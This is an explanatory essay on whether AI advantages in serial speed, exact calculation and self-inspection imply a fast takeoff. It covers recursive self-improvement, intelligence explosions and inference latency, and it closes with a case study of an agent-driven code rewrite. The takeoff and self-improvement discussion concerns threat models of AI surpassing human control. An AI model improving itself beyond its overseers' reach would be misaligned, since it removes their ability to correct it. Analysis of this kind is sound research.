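# Speed, exact arithmetic and self-inspection in AI systems, and what they imply for the pace of AI takeoff

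## What advantages have been claimed, and why they matter for takeoff

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on digital computers, which carry out long sequences of steps very quickly, calculate without slips, and store their programs in a form that other software can read and copy. Human brains do none of this well. Several writers have therefore predicted that an AI that matched people in general ability would already exceed them in speed, exactness and knowledge of its own workings, and so would not stay at the human level for long. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and most of the dispute about it concerns its speed.

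*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, in print 2007) gives an early and unusually full version of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that an AI that reached the human level would stay there only if something blocked every route to further improvement at exactly that level. He thought this too great a coincidence. Humans are the first hominids clever enough to wonder about the matter, so they probably sit near the minimum ability needed to do so, and nothing in their evolutionary history points to a ceiling there.

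Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar view 24 years later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already surpass people in many respects, the researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. They also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if you count collectives of AIs.

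The argument from coincidence is a fairly strong reason to think AI would pass the human level, but a weak basis for predicting when. Ruling out a stop at that level doesn't establish how fast AI would improve, and Yudkowsky himself admitted that nobody knew at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast progress would go after that. A claim about speed has to rest on particular advantages, so the lists of them deserve a close look.

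### Four lists

Yudkowsky wrote that ordinary computer programs definitely have certain advantages over people: they do not get bored, they do not lose their place in a long task, they run simple steps in sequence at great speed, and humans can reconfigure them completely. But he warned that these advantages "will not necessarily carry over to real AI", because a mind built out of programs is no more a computer program than a human is a cell.

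The other part lists ten advantages that "probably" apply to minds in general. One is a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision. Another is better introspection: people can think about their thoughts, but they cannot observe how they form a memory or allocate attention, and a differently built mind might. Yudkowsky also listed much faster serial thinking, the ability to absorb new hardware, the direct sharing of thoughts between AIs, and recursive self-improvement. He included very-high-precision calculation as one of several things the bottom layer of a computer does well. He counted pattern recognition as a human advantage, because neurons support it directly and he expected that imitating it would take a lot of resources. That guess now looks wrong, since pattern recognition is what modern neural networks do best.

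Ten years later, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) sorted the advantages into four categories: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Co-operation was the largest addition. A human worker takes two or three decades to raise and train, whereas copying a digital mind requires only the hardware to run it on, and copies without self-interest could work together with no free riders. The paper dropped high-precision calculation and kept introspection only as a means of self-improvement, suggesting that an AGI might read its own source code and design documents to improve itself.

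According to Sotala, some of the advantages need only better hardware, but nearly all the others require that digital minds be easy to understand and modify. He cited an objection from the researcher Richard Loosemore that intelligent behaviour may arise from the interaction of many small elements in a way that nobody can derive mathematically. Sotala accepted that in that case self-improvement would still be possible, but it would require systematically testing related designs and would be slower.

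The best-known list is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces it. Five entries concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements (transistors switch far faster than neurons), the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed group that includes reliability and lifespan. The five software entries are editability, duplicability, shared goals among copies, shared memories, and new mental modules for tasks such as engineering or programming. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program periodically synchronising their databases, so that each had everything any of them had learned in the previous hour.

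Bostrom mentions precision once in his list, where he remarks that a digital brain with reliable, high-precision components would not need the redundancy that noisy neurons do. This would reduce the number of components, but it has little to do with exact arithmetic. The list has no entry for self-inspection. The closest is editability, but Bostrom's example is of someone adding neurons to one region of an emulated brain to see what happens, which a human scientist could do just as well.

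In 2026, Genewein and colleagues listed six advantages of AI: input and output speed, internal processing speed, working memory and memorisation, the ability to move between computers, lossless copying, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. The list includes neither exact arithmetic nor self-inspection. They write that perhaps the most distinctive feature of AI is that "we know its full algorithmic description", but by "we" they mean humans, not the AI itself. They also raise a doubt about bandwidth, which they credit to Neil Lawrence. Humans communicate through a narrow channel, so they have to form compact, abstract models of the world, but a machine with a wide channel might never need to. Genewein and colleagues think training on human text seems to pass on human abstractions to some extent, but they leave open whether it passes on enough.

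| Claimed advantage | Yudkowsky | Sotala | Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster serial thought | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact calculation | Yes, as a hardware feature | No | In passing | No |
| Inspecting its own workings | Yes | As a means to self-improvement | No | No |
| A special faculty for code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changing its own design | Yes | Yes | As editability | Treated separately, as a route to superintelligence |
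| Copying | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing skills or memories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Genewein and colleagues set out to list properties that grow with more computing power, and exact arithmetic does not become more exact on a bigger machine, so the two omissions in 2026 do not mean they rejected those advantages. But the kind of system under discussion had also changed since 2002, and that change bears on both omitted entries.

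### How a language model works

The early writers mostly had hand-written programs in mind. Yudkowsky pictured programmers assembling subsystems into a "seed AI", which would begin by tidying small parts of its own code and might later invent new algorithms for itself. Sotala supposed that designers could deliberately make an AGI easy to read. Today the debate centres on large language models, whose abilities no programmer wrote.

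A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and multiplies the result by large grids of fixed numbers. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Software then adds the new token to the input and starts the next pass. A 300-word answer takes about 400 forward passes, and each ordinarily can't start until the previous one finishes. The time between one token and the next is called token latency.

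The fixed numbers are the weights, or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. In ordinary use the weights no longer change, but the activations do. These are the temporary numbers that the layers produce while they process a particular input.

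The old notion of "source code" covers two separate things in a trained network, the program that runs the layers and the weights. The program is fairly short and engineers can read it, but it contains almost nothing about what the model can do. The model's abilities lie in the weights, which nobody can read as one reads a program. A model with access to its own files would see the same unexplained numbers as its developers. Sotala's condition that minds be modifiable is therefore met only in the limited sense that anyone with the files can change or copy the weights. It fails in the more important sense, because knowing which change would help is a research problem. Loosemore's objection describes trained networks rather well.

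A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of computation it can perform before it must produce a token. Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, gets around this limit by having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, so that each step becomes input for the later ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems that work this way have improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

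The other addition is tool use. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and surrounding software detects it, runs a calculator or code, and adds the result to the model's input. An AI agent works through long chains of such requests with little human oversight. Yudkowsky had imagined a closer connection, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could connect his brain to a computer and write search programs that fed his intuitive view of the board. Today's models are usually connected to their tools more loosely, receiving results as text between forward passes, much as a person reads them off a screen.

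### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Bostrom measured takeoff by how long machine intelligence takes to go from roughly human level to far above it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. During takeoff, the AI reaches a point he called "crossover", after which it supplies most of the inputs to its own further improvement.

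Tom Davidson, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, used "takeoff" for an earlier period. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate 100%, which is close to where Bostrom's takeoff starts. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast, so readers need to know which interval a forecast covers. Here, takeoff means the later period, from about human level upwards.

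Recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI's improvements make it better at making further improvements, is the mechanism that would make this stretch short. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines. He called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion". The idea has since become a business goal, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a start-up named Recursive that is devoted to it.

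Yudkowsky distinguished weak and strong versions of the loop. In weak self-improvement, an improver that stays the same works on a growing stock of material. Human culture grew this way, as new knowledge made more knowledge easier to acquire while the brain stayed much the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. He still expected human programmers to dominate the early stages, and he did not think anyone could infer from the growth of human culture how fast the strong version would go.

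Recent authors use the term more broadly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether systems build a successor or edit their own files. He also includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that the loop can run through AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres together. The defining feature is that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and a growing AI share of the work does not by itself establish that. Self-inspection matters much less under this broad definition, because a model that writes better training code for its successor contributes to the loop without any insight into its own weights.

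"Faster" also needs care, because it can refer to two different quantities. Serial speed is how fast one line of thought advances when each step must wait for the one before. Parallel scale is how many lines of thought run at once, for example as copies of one model. Sotala used Amdahl's law to show how far apart they can be. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* processors, the job goes faster by a factor of

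1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If nine tenths of a job can be divided perfectly, a thousand processors finish it just under ten times as fast as one, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Increasing serial speed has no such limit, and Sotala calculated that a mind running even 10% faster would gain more than a month each year. He also noted that adding processors is useful in another way, because more of them can handle a larger problem in the same time.

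Operators can trade the number of copies for speed, within limits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, projected that a developer might raise its automated researchers from about 5 to about 100 times human speed by running "only" a million copies. This was a forecast about future hardware, not a measurement, but it shows why a headline number of copies cannot be treated as a speed. The distinction also matters for the "speed explosion", in which faster automated researchers build faster computers to run on.

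### Three tests for a claimed advantage

An advantage can be perfectly real for computers and still make no difference to takeoff. Whether it makes one depends on three questions.

*Does the AI system have it unaided?* For a language model, "unaided" means without an outside program, though the network may write out its reasoning. This check is based on Yudkowsky's warning. A network does not multiply correctly just because the chip it runs on does, just as a brain does not know chemistry just because it obeys the laws of chemistry. If a tool supplies the ability, the advantage belongs to the network and the tool together.

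*Do humans with the same tools have it too?* Yudkowsky's own example of a machine that outworks programmers is the optimising compiler, which translates code into efficient machine instructions and doesn't tire of small details. But programmers use compilers, so they have this advantage too. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that better technology keeps raising human performance, and that in the extreme case people could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one. They therefore define superintelligence against a fixed standard: tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A fixed standard suits a definition, but for the pace of AI research in 2026, the relevant comparison is with a laboratory's staff using all their current tools, including AI models.

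Sotala took a broader form of the same challenge from a 2010 paper by J. Bach, which argued that companies and universities are already agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would add to their power without changing its kind. Sotala replied that an organisation can gain parallel scale by hiring but cannot gain serial speed, and that it loses efficiency as it grows. The reply seems right about serial speed, but it is weaker for the other advantages, many of which an organisation can buy.

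*Does it bear on AI research?* Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective computing power into three yearly factors: about 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from more efficient algorithms, which multiply to roughly 11. Better thinking or coding most directly improves the algorithms. It affects chip manufacture slowly, and spending only through investors. Some advantages that easily meet the other two conditions do poorly on this one. For example, a model can read several books in seconds, which greatly helps in searching the literature but doesn't shorten an experiment that needs a month of training on a given cluster.

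## What sets the speed at which an AI thinks

All four lists of advantages include faster serial thought, and the usual argument for it compares neurons with transistors. Bostrom gave the standard figures in *Superintelligence*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. He added that because neurons are so slow, the brain can perform only about a hundred sequential steps a second and has to rely on doing a great many things in parallel. If the ratio carried over to thought, a machine would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

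Existing AI systems think much more slowly than their chips' clock speeds might suggest. A clock cycle is the smallest unit of a chip's work, and a language model needs an enormous number of cycles, many of which must run one after another, to produce one token. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) estimated how long producing a token takes on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models.

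One estimate starts from a single matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a forward pass. The numbers first have to reach the arithmetic circuits. On the A100, an NVIDIA GPU, fetching them takes about 30 clock cycles from the nearest fast memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. With these and other delays, the chip needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, to finish even the smallest matrix multiplication. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds.

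Erdil then assumed a model with about 100 layers and two multiplications per layer that must run one after the other. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model could add at most about 50 tokens a second to a single answer. This limits only the speed of each answer, since the GPU can work on many users' answers during the same 20 milliseconds. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people, and that total arithmetic per second was a better basis for comparison.

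One commenter on the post replied that the same complaint applies to neurons, because a single firing doesn't accomplish any useful thinking either. The commenter added that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code, or 18,000 lines an hour, which is easily a hundred times what a developer writes, if you ignore quality. Erdil accepted that AI could be faster than people, but not by seven orders of magnitude. He estimated that a quick typist manages about one word a second and a model perhaps 20, while computers multiply 32-bit integers at least ten billion times faster than people do. This contrast seems to me the strongest point in the discussion, because it shows that a machine's speed at one task implies little about its speed at another.

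Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, argued that the limit came from sharing hardware. A GPU reuses the same roughly half a million multiplying circuits for every weight. A machine with a separate circuit for each of 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon, but the engineer estimated that it could run one to two million times faster than the brain. Erdil replied that a brain-sized version, with 10^15 circuits, would cover about two square kilometres, and that light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that designers would divide it into thousands of chips joined by optical links, with each group of chips computing one layer. Neither had worked out a design, and the engineer conceded that slower, shared systems earn far more money from the same silicon. Physics therefore probably allows much more than 50 tokens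 a second, and the practical question is how much a given speed costs.

### Where the time goes

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) replaced the rough estimate with a formula for token latency. The simplified formula has two parts, the time to read the weights from memory and the time for chips to exchange results.

Reading the weights takes time because a GPU stores them in a large memory beside the processor. The processor's own fast memory holds only about 50 megabytes, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every forward pass. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each occupies 140 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so it couldn't hold this model. If it could, it would take about 42 milliseconds to read all the weights at 3.35 terabytes a second, and could produce at most 24 tokens a second. The arithmetic adds no time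 as long as the operator doesn't serve too many users at once, because the chip can calculate while it reads.

The obvious remedy is to divide the weights among several chips, which then read their shares simultaneously. But each chip now has only part of every result. Before the next multiplication can start, the chips must add up their partial results and pass round the total, and the delay hardly depends on how little data they send. If *R* chips form a ring, the data makes *R* − 1 hops to add everything up and another *R* − 1 to distribute the sum. Engineers can cut the grids of weights along both rows and columns, so each exchange involves only about √*N* of the *N* chips. This gives

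token latency = 2*Lrt*(√*N* − 1) + *pP* / (*NB*),

where *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer, *t* the time for one hop, *p* the bytes per weight, *P* the number of weights and *B* the memory bandwidth, meaning the rate at which one chip reads its memory.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, take 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop. Then *Lrt* is 0.32 milliseconds and *pP*/*B* is 41.8 milliseconds, and the formula gives these results:

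| Chips | Exchanging results (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Token latency (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 90 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 221 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 236 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 162 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 82 |

Going from one chip to four saves 31 milliseconds of reading and adds less than one of communication. Going from 100 to 400 saves a third of a millisecond and adds more than six. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best number of chips,

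*N* = (*pP* / (*LrtB*))^(2/3) = (41.8 / 0.32)^(2/3) ≈ 26.

Beyond this point, extra chips make each answer slower. The simple formula overstates the slowdown for very large numbers of chips, because engineers would then connect them in a tree, which needs fewer hops than a ring.

At the optimum, communication takes more than 60% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would therefore raise this model's top speed by only about 31%, while halving the hop time would raise it by 54%. Er's account of the same problem for the chip maker Cerebras, discussed below, attributes the limit to memory bandwidth instead.

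A model's size also limits its speed. Larger models usually have more layers as well as more weights, and Erdil found that for ordinary designs the shortest possible latency grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. This fits measurements of Google's PaLM models fairly well. The models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had best latencies of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds, compared with predicted values of 4, 11 and 33. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of the size in the example, Erdil calculated a ceiling of 234 tokens a second, and in 2024 the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips achieved about 150. For GPT-4, whose design he took from an outside report, he calculated a ceiling of 56, close to his estimate of the year before. All these ceilings assume short inputs, and long inputs slow a model down further.

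### What has moved the limit

Each part of the formula suggests a way to increase the speed. The most direct is to stop fetching the weights. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes how Cerebras does this. The company makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 gigabytes of fast memory on it. A 140-gigabyte model would fit on four wafers. Each would permanently hold some of the layers, so only the activations would travel between wafers. Exchanges within a layer are also faster because they stay on one piece of silicon.

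The software developer Simon Willison recorded speeds for Llama 3.1 70B on Cerebras hardware of 450 tokens a second in August 2024 and about 2,000 in October. The October figure is more than eight times Erdil's ceiling for a model of that size on GPUs. In February 2026, the Canadian start-up Taalas built the weights of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip. The model runs at 17,000 tokens a second on that chip, compared with a GPU ceiling of 966. But it was a year and a half old by then, and Taalas had compressed its weights to between three and six bits each, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

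Shorter weights also speed up models on ordinary GPUs. With 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, the 70-billion-parameter model has a quarter as much data to read, but the formula gives a top speed of about 410 tokens a second, which is only about 75% faster. Communication again takes up most of the remaining time per token.

Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of a forward pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is possible because the whole draft is already available. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. Reading the weights and exchanging results take about as long for five tokens as for one, so checking the draft adds little time. According to *Inference economics of language models*, Epoch AI's summary of work by Erdil that it published,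 this can double the speed of a large model without making its answers worse or raising the cost.

Sparse models, or mixtures of experts, divide most of the weights in each layer into blocks and use only a few blocks for any one token. This always saves arithmetic, but it saves less reading of weights when the operator handles more requests together, because different requests use different blocks. If each token uses one block in *s*, chosen at random, then a batch of *b* requests needs on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b* of the blocks. With one block in eight, the model reads an eighth of the blocks for a single request, about two thirds for eight requests, and nearly all for 32. A sparse model is therefore fastest when few users share it, but it also costs the most per user then.

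Diffusion models don't have to generate tokens one after another. The model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps perhaps a tenth of its predictions and repeats the process with the rest. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of rounds, not the length of the text. Willison measured Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025, and a successor with freely available weights, DiffusionGemma, at 500 or more in June 2026. Google compared Gemini Diffusion's quality with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, so these speeds don't show that diffusion works equally well for the most capable systems.

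### Speeds in 2026 and what they cost

Very high speeds came only with small or specialised models until 13 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, could generate up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI first offered the mode to a small group of customers. It said the mode was up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

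| Date | Model | Method | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Wafer-sized chip | 450 | Company figure |
| Feb 2025 | Mistral Large 2 | Wafer-sized chip | 1,100 | Company figure |
| May 2025 | Gemini Diffusion | Diffusion | 857 | User's measurement |
| Feb 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Weights built into the chip | 17,000 | Company figure |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Wafer-sized chip, smaller model | 1,200 | Company figure |
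| June 2026 | DiffusionGemma | Diffusion | At least 500 | User's measurement |
| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Wafer-sized chip | 750 | Company figure |

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, also has a faster version. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reported for NVIDIA on 1 October that this Ultrafast version was generating tokens up to eight times faster than the standard one. It runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, so large gains no longer depend on wafer-sized chips. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists the mode as available to all users of the model, and also for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither company gave a speed in tokens per second, and *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, had no speed measurement for the model at launch. The highest published speed cited here for a leading general-purpose model is therefore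 GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens per second. That figure is a maximum from the company that sells the service, so typical speeds may well be lower.

Speed costs money mainly because it limits how many requests the chips can handle together. Once a chip has fetched a weight, applying it for a few hundred users takes about as long as applying it for one, so operators save money by combining requests. But combining more requests makes the chips exchange more data at every layer, so every user waits longer. In Erdil's simplified formula, which ignores the volume of data, a token at the highest speed costs only about three times the lowest possible price. He warned that the real range is much wider.

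Anthropic's prices support Aschenbrenner's projection that automated researchers could trade parallel scale for serial speed. In February 2026 the company offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster for six times the price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, as Willison noted. A fast copy produces 2.5 times as many tokens an hour and each token costs six times as much, so running one for an hour costs as much as running 15 standard copies.

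Other offers were cheaper. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the equivalent mode for that model costs twice the standard price of $50 per million output tokens. In August 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot sold its Kimi K2 model at four times the standard speed for twice the price, and planned to raise that to four times the price. Prices also reflect competition and scarce capacity, so they are only a loose guide to what speed costs to produce.

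### How much faster models could become

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that all these systems are still far from any physical limit. A Llama model on Cerebras hardware finished a programming task in about 1,500 milliseconds, and Gwern wouldn't be surprised if the same task could take about 10 milliseconds.

Some of the speedups Gwern proposes come from having the model write less. A programming language designed for models could express a program in far fewer tokens, and training could compress long written reasoning into a few forward passes. Other speedups shorten each pass, for example by removing layers or merging several into one wide layer. The rest come from hardware: faster clocks with extreme cooling, chips with the weights built in, and eventually circuits that use light. He would also run ten copies in parallel and pick the best answer,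 to recover some of the quality lost in shrinking the model.

Gwern presents the figure of 10 milliseconds as a guess. Nobody has combined these methods, and their gains may not multiply, since several remove the same delay. Removing most of a model's layers also produces a different model. But the Taalas chip shows that building the weights into the hardware works, at least for a small network, and nothing in the formula suggests that 750 tokens a second is near a ceiling. Gwern doubted that anyone would need complicated programs in milliseconds. He was more interested in contests, where a slightly quicker opponent can win every time. For example, a robot hand with a fast camera can beat a person at rock-paper-scissors by seeing the move and reacting.

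### Comparison with human language

People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. Erdil's quick typist types one word a second, or 60 a minute. Dividing these rates by 60 gives words per second, and dividing again by 0.75 words per token gives tokens per second. Speech, for example, comes to 150 / 60 / 0.75 = 3.3 tokens per second.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (about 54) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (up to 750) |
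|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 60 | 1.3 | 40 times faster | 560 times faster |
| Speaking | 150 | 3.3 | 16 times faster | 225 times faster |
| Reading | 240 | 5.3 | 10 times faster | 140 times faster |

By this measure, Erdil understated the speed of the models of 2024. He called 50 tokens a second "not too far from human reading speed", but it is over nine times the usual reading speed. Epoch AI gives 10 tokens a second as the old benchmark for human reading, and even that is 450 words a minute, which few people sustain. The table also understates how fast models read, because a model has its whole input from the start and can process many of those tokens in parallel. The wait between tokens applies only to what it writes.

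One can redo Bostrom's comparison by counting each layer of a model as one neural step, though this equivalence is crude. At 236 tokens a second, the 80-layer model in the worked example passes through about 19,000 layers a second, or 190 times the brain's hundred steps. This ratio is in the same range as the ratios for language and far below ten million.

People who work with a fast model can delegate more to it, but if they want to check every word, they can go only as fast as they read, which is about five tokens a second.

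### Why a token is not a thought

All these ratios compare rates of producing words, and a word from a model may represent much less thinking than a word from a person. Erdil used an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and estimated that a forward pass of a leading model in 2024 took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations. A person who speaks 3.3 tokens a second would then use about 3 × 10^14 operations per token, between 300 and 3,000 times as many as the model. That is enough to cancel the model's whole advantage in speaking speed. However, the estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with choosing words. As a commenter objected, the number of operations in a brain also doesn't show how many a better-designed system would need for the same result.

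Models make up for how little each token contributes by writing more tokens. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before giving a 200-token answer to a hard question. At 54 tokens a second, the user waits more than six minutes, and the visible answer averages about half a token a second, slower than typing. At 750 tokens a second, the wait is 27 seconds. OpenAI lets developers choose how much a model reasons, and in its guide it advises them to raise the setting on one of its models only if the better answers are worth the extra time and tokens.

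The number of tokens a model uses can affect how long it takes as much as the time per token does. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting used 42 million output tokens to complete a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 62 million for comparable models. At equal token speeds, it would finish in about two thirds of the time. Tasks also include time spent waiting for tools, which generating tokens faster doesn't shorten.

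Greater capability usually means less speed, because larger models tend to be slower. When Willison asked GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it finished much sooner than the full model but drew a considerably worse picture. Erdil objected to calling the smaller model in such a pair the faster thinker, since by that logic a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. Another commenter suggested comparing times only on the harder tasks that both systems can do, and estimated that the language models of the day did those tasks at 10 to 100 times human speed.

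Even on those tasks, the machine may not be faster. Erdil's example was chess in 1997, when programs on home computers could match the best human players only with far more time. A future model that reaches expert level at research through very long written reasoning could likewise be slower than human experts at first.

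## Writing code, and speed on whole tasks

Programming is the ability that people most often call superhuman in today's models, and Yudkowsky put a special sense for code on his list long before any model had one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the claim some support, reporting that public models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Engineers have also published timings for whole programming projects, which show how far fast token generation leads to fast finished work.

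Code suits language models for several reasons. A program is text, so a model can write one without hands or a camera. AI developers train models on the vast amount of code that programmers have published. Most importantly, a computer can check a program by running it. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, software can therefore mark a huge number of attempts without human help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, credits this kind of training with gains in coding and mathematics. Such training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

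A model that accepts a million tokens of input can also take in about 100,000 lines of code at once, since a line takes roughly ten tokens. That is far more than a programmer can remember exactly. Larger programs don't fit, so agents have to work on them in parts.

### Where an agent's time goes

To fix a bug, an AI agent reads the bug report and the relevant files, edits some lines, and has other software compile the program and run its tests. If there are errors, the agent reads them, edits the code again, and has the tests rerun. When the tests pass, it usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that people can review before merging them into the main program.

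| Step | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The model takes in files and error messages | Input processing, which is fast because it runs in parallel |
| Edit | The model writes reasoning and new code | Token latency |
| Compile | A compiler turns the code into a working program | The compiler and the machine it runs on |
| Test | The program runs on cases with known answers | The tests, from seconds to hours |
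| Revise | The model reads the failures and edits again | Token latency |
| Review | A person reads the change and accepts or rejects it | Human reading speed, and when the reviewer is free |

If one round takes a minute of writing and a minute of compiling and testing, a model that writes 14 times faster cuts the round from 120 seconds to about 64. Even instant writing would leave 60. Engineers can also speed up compiling and testing by buying more machines or splitting up the tests, but that is separate from making the model faster.

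### Two large rewrites

The most fully documented case is Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026 (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source, but he gives enough figures for outsiders to check some of his conclusions.

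Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and had it turn the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he had up to 64 agents work on all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two more looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

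According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing the compiler errors, of which Sumner counted about 16,000, took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went to getting the program to start, passing the tests on six platforms and cleaning up. Some delays had nothing to do with the model. A single slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, some tests took more than a minute each, and the machine crashed several times after running out of disk space.

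Sumner's totals suggest that the port was fast more because many agents worked in parallel than because each one wrote quickly. The agents wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, or about 730 a second, which is close to what GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode can write in a single answer. If all 64 agents ran throughout, each averaged about 11 tokens a second. That is around eight times as fast as a quick typist but well below the 50 or so that a leading model ordinarily generates, so the agents probably spent most of their time reading, waiting or idle. The port added about a million lines, or ten million tokens, to the program, so more than 98% of what the agents wrote was reasoning, review comments or code that they later replaced.

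Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents that shared a copy of the files kept interfering with each other's work, until he banned the commands responsible. He also read much of the new code beside the old, made sure the tests were really running, and decided when to merge.

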